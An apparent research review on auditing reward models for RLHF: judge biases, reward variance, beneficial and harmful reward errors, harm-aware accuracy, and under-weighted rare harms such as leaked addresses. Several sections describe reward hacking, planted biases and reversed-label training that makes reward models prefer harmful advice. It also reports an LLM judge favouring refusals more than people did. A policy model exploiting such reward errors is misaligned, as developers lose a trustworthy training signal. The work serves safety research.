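*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices with people's on 27,734 pairs of answers to questions without a single correct answer. The model agreed with people 68% of the time and with two other language models about 82% of the time. It chose the second answer in 61% of cases and favoured refusals more than people did. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched automatically for biases in language models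 acting as judges and reported between 14 and 48 in each of seven small open-weight models. Those counts are probably too high, because the paper treated any increase in a judge's error rate as confirmation of a bias. But there is little reason to think that judges are free of undiscovered biases of their own.

A biased judge can cause false alarms, which a person can catch by reading the pairs. Missed errors are harder to deal with, because the search looks for disagreement between the reward model and the judge and cannot detect a fault they share. If both prefer confident wording to accurate wording, confident wording never becomes a candidate. A human judge could share the fault too, but this is more of a worry with a language model as judge, because agreement among language models is high.

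Some of the ten biases are arguably desirable. A developer might want a chatbot to suggest professional help to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory, or to explain how to report wrongdoing. There is some evidence that language models and people differ on the second. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, judging answers from a Reddit legal advice forum, favoured detailed advice over simply telling the user to contact the police by about 16 percentage points more than Reddit users did. This finding suggests that a person should decide whether the police checklist is a fault, though it doesn't settle the question, because it involved a different judge and a different kind of question.

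The rewrites also raise doubt, because a language model asked to change one thing often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to change whether they began with one. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review that began with a vowel scored −7.6 with its errors and −5.6 after rewriting, as if the reward model disliked opening vowels. Their remedy is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review began with a vowel again and still scored −5.6, so the apparent effect vanished. The method works if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the attribute.

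Wang and colleagues usually compare a rewrite with the original answer to save money, but they have other safeguards. A language model given pairs of originals and rewrites guessed the intended attribute almost exactly in 93% of cases, and another gave most rewrites 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. Using three rewriters also helps, but it exposes a weakness. For two of the ten biases, encouraging the user to gather evidence and describing mistakes that lead to discovery, the reward model's clear preference came from one pair of rewriters and the judge's clear dislike from another, so only one of the three rewriters produced both.

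Another difficulty remains whichever rewriter is used. Many of the original answers in the published examples are refusals one short sentence long, such as "I can't help with that". Adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional more than doubles the length of such an answer. The reward model may be rewarding the mention of a professional, or it may score a bare refusal higher with almost any addition. Adding an unrelated but harmless sentence to the same refusals would help distinguish these two explanations.

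The search needs no list of attributes, but it does depend on a list of 20 topics, which Wang and colleagues wrote by hand, partly by guessing where interesting answers might turn up. It would miss a bias that appears only in other topics, just as an auditor working from a list of categories would miss a bias outside them. A separate problem is that a language model wrote the prompts, which may not closely resemble what real users send.

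Nobody knows what share of a reward model's biases the search finds, because nobody has a complete list of them. *UNMASK* (2026) offers some reassurance that open-ended searches recover familiar patterns. Its discovery method, applied to the answer pairs in *RewardBench 2*, picked out length, formatting and apologetic refusals without being prompted to look for them. But it found these patterns in the benchmark's labels, not in a reward model's scores.

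Wang and colleagues tested their method by planting biases. They altered a reward model's scores to favour answers that opened with a word like "Sure", used section headings or contained lists, then checked whether the first step of the search proposed the right attribute. It often did, even when random noise almost hid the planted bias. This suggests that the language model partly proposes whatever features stand out, regardless of the scores, which makes the result less impressive. How common the feature was in the sampled answers mattered more. The first step did best when a fair number of answers had the feature and a fair number lacked it, and poorly when the feature was rare.

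Relying on sampled answers is a serious limitation for anyone worried about rare harms. If none of the sampled answers gives out a private address, the language model has no example from which to propose that the reward model rewards such answers. Later rounds can reach features that no sampled answer contains, as they did with triple spaces, but only through a related feature that stays in the search long enough. Even a bias that the search finds may involve a feature too rare for a policy to learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about triple spaces between words, which appeared in none of the sampled answers they checked.

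## The case for judging errors by what the trained model would write

Triple spaces are one case of a more general point. Two overlapping teams at Princeton, Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues, develop it with theory and experiments. They argue that how much a reward model error matters depends on the policy and on how developers use the scores, so an auditor cannot judge this by studying the reward model alone.

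### Which answers to test, and how far apart their scores are

Razin and colleagues argue that auditors should measure a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers to the training prompts. They trained five reward models for a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. One was trained only on pairs of Pythia's answers, another only on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the other three on mixtures of the two. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, labelled all the pairs and stood in for the true reward.

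The reward model trained on UltraFeedback pairs ranked 76.2% of pairs of UltraFeedback's answers correctly, compared with 63.0% for the one trained on Pythia's answers. On pairs of Pythia's answers, the UltraFeedback-trained model was less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 66.0%. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset's answers but low accuracy on the policy's own answers tend to work poorly for training and to cause reward hacking, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

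Their other point concerns the distance between scores, which ranking accuracy ignores. They measure it by the reward variance for a prompt x:

Var(x) = E[(r(x, y) − V(x))²]

Here y is an answer that the policy writes and V(x) is the average score of its answers to x. The variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely, so if the probable answers score nearly the same, the policy has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result covers the true reward as well as the proxy.

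So a policy can improve very slowly even when its reward model ranks every pair correctly. It can also improve quickly for a while under a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if that reward model gives a high score to one good answer the policy already writes fairly often and much lower scores to everything else.

To test this, the researchers squeezed ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate by construction, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on ArmoRM's unaltered scores. Across six reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.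 The negative correlation should not be generalised, because there were only six models and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, since with the imperfect reward models the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall.

A theorem in *MMR1* (2025) complements this result by showing that, for a basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance on the prompt. Although low variance limits progress, high variance guarantees some expected improvement, but only in the reward used for training.

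In one respect, this theory supports reading category errors as blind spots. In the earlier example of leniency, declining scored 2 points above complying on prompts about violence but only 0.2 points above it on prompts about private information. The reward variance is 0.36 for violence and 0.0036 for private information, so the policy would learn to decline requests for private information much more slowly. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not obviously help, because it also amplifies the noise in training, and it didn't change the trends in Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

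However, high variance can come from the wrong source. In a second experiment, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) that gaps between better and worse answers help training, while gaps between equally good answers harm it. One of their prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gives −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won no Wimbledon title that year.

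To see whether a policy learns from such gaps, they trained reward models mostly on pairs about following precise instructions, with a minority of pairs that favoured the more hedged of two equally correct answers. When those pairs made up 20% of the total, the policy first got better at following instructions, then hedged more and more and got worse at the task. Giving answers with similar scores the same reward reduced the problem. They also tried this remedy with four published reward models and reported 10 clear improvements in 24 comparisons and no significant losses, although one run that used it failed badly on mathematics. All of these experiments used one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

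### How one wrong score changes training

Shang and colleagues ask what a wrong score on a particular answer does to the policy. They treat the policy as assigning each answer a number, its logit, with the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Training changes the logits so as to raise V, the average proxy reward. In the simplest case, where training on one answer leaves the logits of the others alone (the answers' feature vectors are "orthonormal"), each logit changes at the rate

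d logit(y)/dt = π(y) · A(y), where A(y) = r(y) − V

A(y) is the advantage, the answer's score minus the current average. An answer's logit rises if it scores above average, and rises faster the more often the policy writes it.

The theory makes three main simplifications. The policy is a linear softmax, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, whereas a language model is a deep neural network. The theory covers only one prompt. Training follows the exact gradient, as if the policy tried every possible answer at each step, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The equation also leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

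One of the paper's small experiments shows why an error can help. The policy has five possible answers. The last two columns below show the equation's results at the start of training, first with the true rewards and then with a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Logit's rate of change, true rewards | Logit's rate of change, mediocre answer scored −1 |
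|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad answers | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's because the policy writes it ten times as often. The best answer's probability therefore falls at first, even though its logit is rising. The policy settles on the mediocre answer, and once it writes almost nothing else, its rewards vary too little for it to learn much more. With the wrong score, the policy moves directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error and prove that the time it saves can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out improbable enough.

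The example also shows a limit to what an auditor can learn from variance. At the start of training, the variance is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the wrong score, so an auditor comparing only these values would have favoured the true rewards, even though training with them is slower. The variance under the true rewards collapses only later, as the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

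The same equation explains when errors do harm. If a bad answer scores higher than the best one, training can lead the policy to the bad answer, which is ordinary reward hacking. The policy can also get stuck for a long time on a bad answer with a middling score, as it did on the mediocre answer above, if it writes that answer often and the answer scores above average.

Other errors are benign, meaning that they make little difference. Suppose a bad answer deserves −1 and gets −0.5, while the average score is 0. Its advantage is negative either way and stays negative, because the average never falls during this idealised training. The answer therefore generally loses probability. (An error that underrates the best answer does matter.) An error is also benign if the policy hardly ever writes the answer, because π(y) multiplies the advantage and keeps the rate of change small.

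For rare harms, whether an error is benign depends almost entirely on this last reason. If a policy either supplies a private address or declines, and the reward model wrongly scores supplying it higher, then supplying it scores above the average of the two and has a positive advantage. The error is benign only if the policy seldom supplies addresses.

"Benign" also has a narrow meaning here. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on the average true reward, which may barely change when a very dangerous answer becomes slightly more common. A developer could reasonably consider an error serious even if it is benign by this measure.

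In real language models, training on one answer also affects similar ones. The general version of the equation adds a term for every other answer, which depends on how closely the two answers' features match. If the features of the best and mediocre answers point in opposing directions, the delay gets worse. If they are very similar, a decent score for the mediocre answer may be necessary for the policy to reach the best one. This complicates the reassuring conclusion about improbable answers. A rare harmful answer could become more common because it resembles a frequent, high-scoring answer, even if the reward model scores the harmful one correctly.

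Shang and colleagues tested the idea of beneficial errors by training language models to write answers that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb and having each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the outset, Qwen3-1.7B could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the stricter reward. However, in about half the runs with the stricter reward in that setting, the model learned neither constraint. With other pairs of constraints, partial credit sometimes worked well even when one started out much easier.

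### When improbable completions matter

The formula for the ideal policy seems to contradict the claim that errors on improbable answers are harmless. Suppose the reference policy writes a harmful completion once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 2 points above all the others. At β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the completion's odds by exp(2/0.2), or about 22,000, so the ideal policy writes it 69% of the time. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds by only 7.4, so the ideal policy writes it 0.07% of the time. The completion makes up half of the ideal policy's answers when the score gap equals β times the natural logarithm of the starting odds against it. That logarithm is 9.2 here, so the required gap is 1.8 points at β = 0.2 and 9.2 points at β = 1.

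The KL penalty permits this because it depends on probabilities, not scores. Raising the completion's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 produces a divergence of 0.036 and adds 0.020 to the average reward. At β = 1 the penalty is larger than the gain, but at β = 0.2 the penalty is only 0.007, so the change is a net gain. If the score gap were 1,000 points instead of 2, the same divergence would raise the average reward by 9.9.

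Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this extreme case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and proved that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge errors are not rare enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the reference policy. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, which makes this less of a worry for ordinary reward models. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which limits how far the proxy reward can rise in heavy-tailed cases.

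Shang and colleagues' result is compatible with the 69% because it covers a limited training time. They compare two training runs, one on the proxy reward and one on the true reward, where the two rewards differ only on a set of completions Z. Suppose the starting policy gives Z a total probability of at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest error on Z and B is the length of the longest feature vector. Then, until time T, no group of completions has a probability that differs by more than ε between the two policies. The permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially as T grows, so the result doesn't say where the policy ends up after unlimited training.

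The guarantee is also very cautious. For a completion that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, with Δ = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, it lasts until T = 0.46. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so at the learning rate of 0.1 that Shang and colleagues use in their small experiments, the guarantee would cover fewer than five steps. The logit equation itself suggests a far longer delay. If all other completions have the same score, the harmful one needs more than 1,000 units of time to double its probability, about 100 times as long as a completion that starts at 1 in 100. The ideal policy may write the harmful completion most of the time, but a short training run would stop long before reaching that policy.

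Sampling makes the delay even longer, or at least more dependent on luck. Shang and colleagues' main experiments used 9,808 training prompts, with four sampled answers to each and two passes, for a total of about 78,000 answers. A kind of completion with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every prompt would turn up about eight times. If only 1% of the prompts could elicit it, there would be a 92% chance that it never turned up, in which case the reward model could not overrate it during training. These figures assume that the probability does not change during training. Those experiments set β at 0.01, and at that value the ideal policy would write the completion almost every time, so the short training protected against it much more than the penalty did.

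How the scores are used matters as much as the length of training. In best-of-N sampling with N = 16, the system can select the harmful completion only if it appears among the 16 samples, which happens 0.16% of the time. Best-of-N can never make a completion more than N times as common, however badly the reward model overrates it. Razin and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because the method uses only the order of the scores. The same reward model could therefore be ideal for best-of-N but make RLHF slow.

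### Harm-aware ranking accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned their classification into a measure that auditors can use. Harm-aware ranking accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected answer scores below the average for the policy's own answers to that prompt. A test item therefore counts as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < max(score of the chosen answer, V̄)

where V̄ is the average score of ten answers sampled from the policy before training. Suppose V̄ is 1.0 and the chosen answer scores 0.2. A rejected answer with a score of 0.6 is forgiven, because training should make it rarer anyway, but one with a score of 1.4 still counts as an error. A weighted version also gives less weight to items whose answers the policy is unlikely to write.

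The "harm" in the name refers to harm to the training run. A reward model that is lenient but ranks every pair correctly gets a perfect score on this measure, as it does on ordinary accuracy.

To test the measure, the researchers trained four small language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models. They used UltraFeedback prompts and repeated each combination three times. ArmoRM again stood in for the true reward. They then checked how well each kind of accuracy predicted the increase in true reward.

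Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Weighting by probability did not reliably help. Similar trends appeared with another dataset, with another reward model as the true reward, and with a GPT model judging the answers. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* predicted the results much less well than accuracy on the training prompts, which supports Razin and colleagues' advice about where to measure accuracy.

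The benefit of harm-aware accuracy varied with the policy. For both Llama models, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also raised the true reward most. Picking by ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% of the possible gain for the larger Llama and 18% for the smaller. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, picking by harm-aware accuracy lost 22% of the possible gain, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures were identical for ten of the 13 reward models and nearly identical for the other three. This policy had not yet been trained to answer as an assistant, so its own answers may have scored so low that hardly any rejected answer fell below their average.

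One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, had the same ordinary accuracy of 82.8% in all four cases, since the test pairs did not change, but the results of training were very different:

| Policy | Harm-aware accuracy | Change in true reward | Share of answers that the GPT judge preferred to the untrained policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.2% | +0.22 | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 85.0% | −1.95 | 0.9% |
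| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 85.4% | +0.28 | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 83.2% | −0.97 | 19.1% |

This reward model produced the largest rise in true reward of all 13 for OLMo, but it almost ruined the policy for the smaller Llama. This is strong evidence that a reward model's effect depends on the policy. It also counts against harm-aware accuracy, which differed by less than half a percentage point between the two.

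The experiments provide limited evidence about rare harms. UltraFeedback's prompts are mostly general requests, and the outcome is averaged over all of them, so a policy could improve on average while getting worse at some uncommon kind of request. ArmoRM also has faults, such as the weakness on discrimination that Ghazaryan and Dönmez found, and any error it shares with a reward model under test would not count as an error.

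### If the policy changes

Someone who reads category errors as blind spots can reply that an error is benign only for a particular policy. Training changes the policy, and a later stage can make a completion common that was once improbable. Other developers may also use the same reward model with a different policy, a longer run or a smaller β. An auditor of a public reward model usually can't know which policies the model will be used to train. If the auditor had tried internlm2-1_8b-reward only with OLMo, that reward model would have looked like the best choice available.

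OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward error whose effects spread. The reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality also favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, this reward scored answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

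OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as the model mentioned the creatures more often with those instructions, its mentions without them rose by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's answers also became training examples for later models, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had removed the faulty reward by then, but GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause.

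An auditor who judged the error by the share of ordinary use it affected would probably have dismissed it. The case is still consistent with Shang and colleagues' claim about improbable answers, because the policy wrote about goblins often enough under the Nerdy instructions to earn the reward. It suggests that an auditor should check how likely an answer is under each set of instructions used in training, since an answer rare on average may be common under one of them. The habit was also harmless, and other parts of training might have done more to suppress a dangerous one.

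Not every reward becomes less reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four other language models, then left it unchanged while training Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers had an answer key, so they could check all 25,600 of the policy's answers in each run, and the gap between the reward and the truth stayed flat. Checking the policy's answers this way during training would reveal when a benign error was becoming harmful. Most rare harms have no answer key, so people or another model would have to label the answers. If a harm appears in 1 in 10,000 answers, they would have to label about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example.

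## Why rare kinds of harm get too little weight in training

A harm that appears once in 10,000 answers is expensive to check for, and its rarity can also leave the reward model poorly trained on it. Developers train a reward model to lower its average loss over all pairs. If the pairs are grouped by kind of harm, that average is

L = Σ p(c) · L(c)

where p(c) is category c's share of the pairs and L(c) is the average loss within the category. Lowering L(c) by some amount lowers L by only p(c) times as much.

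For example, Harandizadeh and colleagues counted 24,017 red-team conversations in their three categories, of which 1,713, or 7.1%, concerned information hazards. If every conversation supplied the same number of training pairs, cutting the loss on information hazards by 0.30 would lower the average loss by 0.021, and so would cutting the loss on everything else by about 0.023. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about mixing preference datasets for different tasks, where the larger dataset gets more weight if every pair counts equally.

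These counts are only an illustration, because Anthropic trained its reward model on a different mix. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the harmlessness comparisons came from attacks on a single assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest. Information hazards made up 10% of conversations with prompted assistants of all sizes. But the reward model also learned from a larger number of helpfulness comparisons, so information hazards probably made up less than 5% of all the comparisons it was trained on.

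A harm category's small share of the training data can cause errors when training stops early or when fitting one category worsens the fit to another. If a reward model could fit each category separately and trained for long enough, it would reach the lowest possible loss in all of them, whatever their shares.

To see the effect of stopping early, suppose that labellers prefer a refusal to a harmful answer 95% of the time in every category. The best score gap is then 2.9 points. If the reward model learns the gap g for each category separately, starting from zero and using plain gradient descent, the gap grows at the rate

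dg/dt = p(c) · [0.95 − σ(g)]

where σ is the logistic function. A category with a 7.1% share takes 13 times as long to reach any given gap as the other 92.9% of the data. When the gap for the common categories reaches 2 points, the gap for the rare one is only 0.35. With the reference policy and β of the earlier leniency example, the ideal policy would comply with 0.2% of harmful requests of the common kinds and 5.2% of the rare kind.

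Competition between common and rare categories can cause errors that longer training does not fix. Suppose that labellers prefer answers containing a street address 80% of the time for ordinary requests, but only 5% of the time for requests to locate a private individual. A reward model that cannot tell these requests apart learns the same score gap between answers with and without an address for both. If ordinary requests make up 92.9% of the training comparisons and requests to locate someone make up 7.1%, the model predicts a 74.7% preference for answers with an address and scores them 1.1 points higher, including when the address is a private individual's home.

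In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) kept the training set at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share about harmlessness from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In the extreme case, with no harmlessness comparisons, the reward models did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer. A reward model trained without examples of a harm may favor harmful answers rather than be neutral, because it may apply a preference for helpful answers where that preference is wrong.

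### What makes the effect weaker or stronger

Larger models are better at telling such cases apart. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Larger models were also less sensitive to the mix of data, but their accuracy still dropped steeply when one kind of comparison was almost absent.

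Rare categories can also benefit from what a reward model learns about common ones. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of either medical or financial advice, with the labels reversed so that harmful advice counted as better. Before this training, the one built on Llama never preferred harmful advice in the test pairs. It did so in 86% of pairs from seven other fields, such as law and home safety, after training on medical advice, and in 97% after training on financial advice. The reward model evidently represents harmful advice in a similar way across fields, so correct labels for one field probably help with others too.

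This sharing has limits. On open-ended questions, such as what to do as ruler of the world, the same reward models preferred the harmful answer in only 17% and 37% of pairs. Their accuracy on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* fell from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8%, so they kept most of what they had learned there. Examples of other harms may help less with requests for someone's address, because the harm comes from disclosing information rather than from bad guidance.

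The number of examples matters separately from their share. Adding a million pairs about cooking would reduce the share of information hazards to almost nothing without removing any examples of them. The uncertainty in an estimated gap shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a category with a thirteenth as many examples has about 3.6 times the uncertainty. The examples may also be repetitive. Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of their 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and that some workers reused a template with a few words changed.

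Ambiguous labels make the problem worse. If labellers prefer the refusal only 60% of the time instead of 95%, the best gap falls from 2.9 points to 0.4, however many pairs there are. Labels are especially likely to be ambiguous when the harm involves private information. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks seeking personal details, and noticed that some of the addresses the assistant gave seemed to be invented. A labeller usually cannot tell whether an address is real, and may reasonably be unsure how harmful a fictitious one is.

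### Neglect or a judgement about severity

An alternative explanation for a low penalty on information hazards is that the workers who labelled the data may have considered these hazards less harmful, in which case the reward model learned their judgement correctly. Anthropic did not define "harmful", so after each turn of a conversation, the worker chose the more harmful of two possible responses by their own standard.

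People judge some kinds of harm more severely than others. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Prompts involving immediate, tangible dangers, such as crime and harm to children, tended to get higher ratings, while those involving psychological and social harm tended to get lower ones. Prompts involving fundamental rights also tended to get higher ratings, so it is unclear whether private information would be rated high or low. People disagreed most about prompts of moderate to high harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed the same data and found that ratings could differ by 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording. For images, *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found that crowd workers' ratings matched severity less closely for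 bias than for sexual or violent content.

However, workers' judgements about severity could have affected Anthropic's reward model only indirectly. Workers chose between two responses to the same message, so none of them compared a leaked address with instructions for a bomb. A worker who saw little harm in leaking an address might have chosen between the two responses almost at random, or for an unrelated reason. If the severity explanation is right, workers should have chosen less consistently between leaking an address and declining than between, say, explaining how to make a bomb and declining. Harandizadeh and colleagues compared average scores, which can't show whether this happened.

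The two explanations also overlap. Workers chose their own topics, and someone who sees no harm in sharing a phone number is less likely to ask for one when trying to make the assistant misbehave. Harandizadeh and colleagues attribute the uneven counts to workers' intuitions about harm. A category could therefore be both rare and leniently scored because workers did not take it seriously, even if its rarity had no effect on training.

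Which harms are rare varies by dataset. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers safety judgements about images, privacy is the second-largest category of harm, with 5.9% of 228,727 judgements. Defamation accounts for 0.11%, or 259 judgements. An auditor who suspects that a kind of harm was neglected should count its examples in the reward model's own training data, if that data is available.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the share of the training loss that comes from privacy pairs while keeping their labels fixed. Researchers would train several reward models on the same privacy pairs, weighted to make up 1%, 7%, 25% or 50% of the total loss, and then measure the gap between the scores for declining and complying on new privacy prompts. If the gap grew with the share, low weight would be at least part of the cause. If it stayed the same, the researchers could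 keep the share fixed and have specialists relabel the pairs under a written definition of harm. A wider gap after relabelling would suggest that the original judgements were a cause.

Bai and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, but it compared helpfulness with harmlessness as a whole, and it changed the number of examples along with their share. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) provides data useful for a better test, because it labels 19 categories of harm separately from three levels of severity. Researchers could use it to compare rare and common harms that labellers considered equally severe.

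### When most labellers want something else

A minority can also be a group of labellers. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study what a single reward model learns from people who have different goals but all object to unsafe behaviour. They assume that everyone subtracts a penalty K for each unsafe step. They prove that if K is large enough to outweigh any difference in personal goals, a reward model trained on unlimited data scores every safe sequence of actions above every unsafe one. This holds no matter how unevenly the data are divided among the people.

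Their other main theorem concerns matters on which people disagree. If one group supplies more than a certain share of the data, the reward model's ranking matches that group's ranking exactly. With n possible sequences, this share is

(n − 1) / (N + n)

where N is the smallest number of sequences that the group ranks between any two on which people disagree. N is in fact always 0, because people who disagree at all must disagree about two sequences that are tied or adjacent in the group's ranking. The required share is therefore 90% for 10 sequences and 99% for 100, which makes complete takeover a demanding condition.

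A partial bias appears sooner. Lin and Brown trained reward models for simulated control tasks in which the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward models scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, as the first theorem predicts, but also overrated whatever the majority was trying to achieve. In a small language task, two simulated users supplied 80% and 20% of the preferences, and both preferred safe answers. Lin and Brown then combined the learned reward with the reward for a new task. With a 25% weight on the learned reward, the safety cost was 0.22, little better than the 0.24 without it. With a 75% weight, the system avoided harmful answers but did poorly at the task. Their alternative method learns several behaviours from the preferences and chooses among them. It had a safety cost of 0.00, but its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 when safety was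 ignored.

These results are about imbalance between people, not between kinds of harm, so they apply only partly here. The first theorem does not guarantee that a rare harm gets enough weight, even if everyone objects to it, because it assumes unlimited data, which removes the problem of having few examples, and guarantees only the order of the scores, which can still be too lenient. If most labellers do not object to sharing an address, the theorem does not apply, and giving the privacy pairs more weight would not change which side is in the majority.

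### A proposal about circuits for rare cases

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, suggests looking for the problem inside the reward model. The hypothesis is that separate circuits, groups of neurons that work together, handle rare preferences and become unreliable because they get little training. Liu states a bound on the loss for rare cases:

L(rare) ≤ L(common) + C · √(k · log(1/δ)) / √N + b · D

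Here k is the number of circuits specialised in rare cases, N is the number of rare examples, D measures how differently the rare and common circuits behave, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and C and b are constants. Quadrupling the rare examples would halve the middle term but leave the last term unchanged.

Liu proposes to find the circuits by comparing neuron activity on rare and common cases, then to alter that activity and see whether the scores change. Developers could then generate training examples that activate the weak circuits. Liu gives no proof of the bound and reports no experiments. Puri and Prakash's results give some reason for doubt, because a change learned from one kind of harmful advice spread readily to others. However, they did not look for circuits specialised in rare cases.

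### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give rare pairs more weight or to repeat them. Each information-hazard pair would have to count 13 times to match everything else combined. This speeds up learning but adds no new examples, and it also multiplies the weight of any labelling errors in those pairs by 13.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on five safety classifiers, which label a conversation harmful or safe. Only 3.6% of the training pairs were harmful. The main measure was how many harmful pairs a classifier caught in a validation set. Two classifiers did best with oversampling (repeating harmful pairs), one with a weighted loss, one with focal loss (putting more weight on examples that the classifier finds hard), and one with ordinary training. None did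 best with undersampling, which discards common pairs. Reaching the paper's target of 20% harmful pairs that way would have meant discarding about 85% of the safe ones. The results suggest that a developer has to test these methods on the model in question.

Worst-group training adjusts the weights automatically, moving weight to whichever group has the highest loss. A group with ambiguous labels always has a high loss, so this can waste effort on pairs that no model could predict. Corrado and colleagues address the problem by first training a specialist model on each task. They then train a general model and give more weight to tasks on which its loss exceeds the specialist's by the largest amount. They tested this with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The figures are average benchmark scores:

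| Tasks | Every pair counts equally | Every task sampled equally | AutoMixAlign, reweighting | AutoMixAlign, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 49.4 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Helpfulness and coding | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| All three | 51.0 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 53.2 |

The method takes about as much compute as two ordinary training runs. When the tasks were only helpfulness and harmlessness, it did barely better than sampling them equally, but equal sampling did badly when all three tasks were trained together. The harmlessness score was above 95% however the data was mixed, so the gains came mostly from the other tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method would improve training on a neglected kind of harm.

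Worst-group training also requires someone to define the groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) avoids this by reweighting the pairs in each batch towards the worst case within a set distance of the training data. But the pairs with the highest loss are often mislabelled, and this method has no specialist model to help identify the mislabelled pairs.

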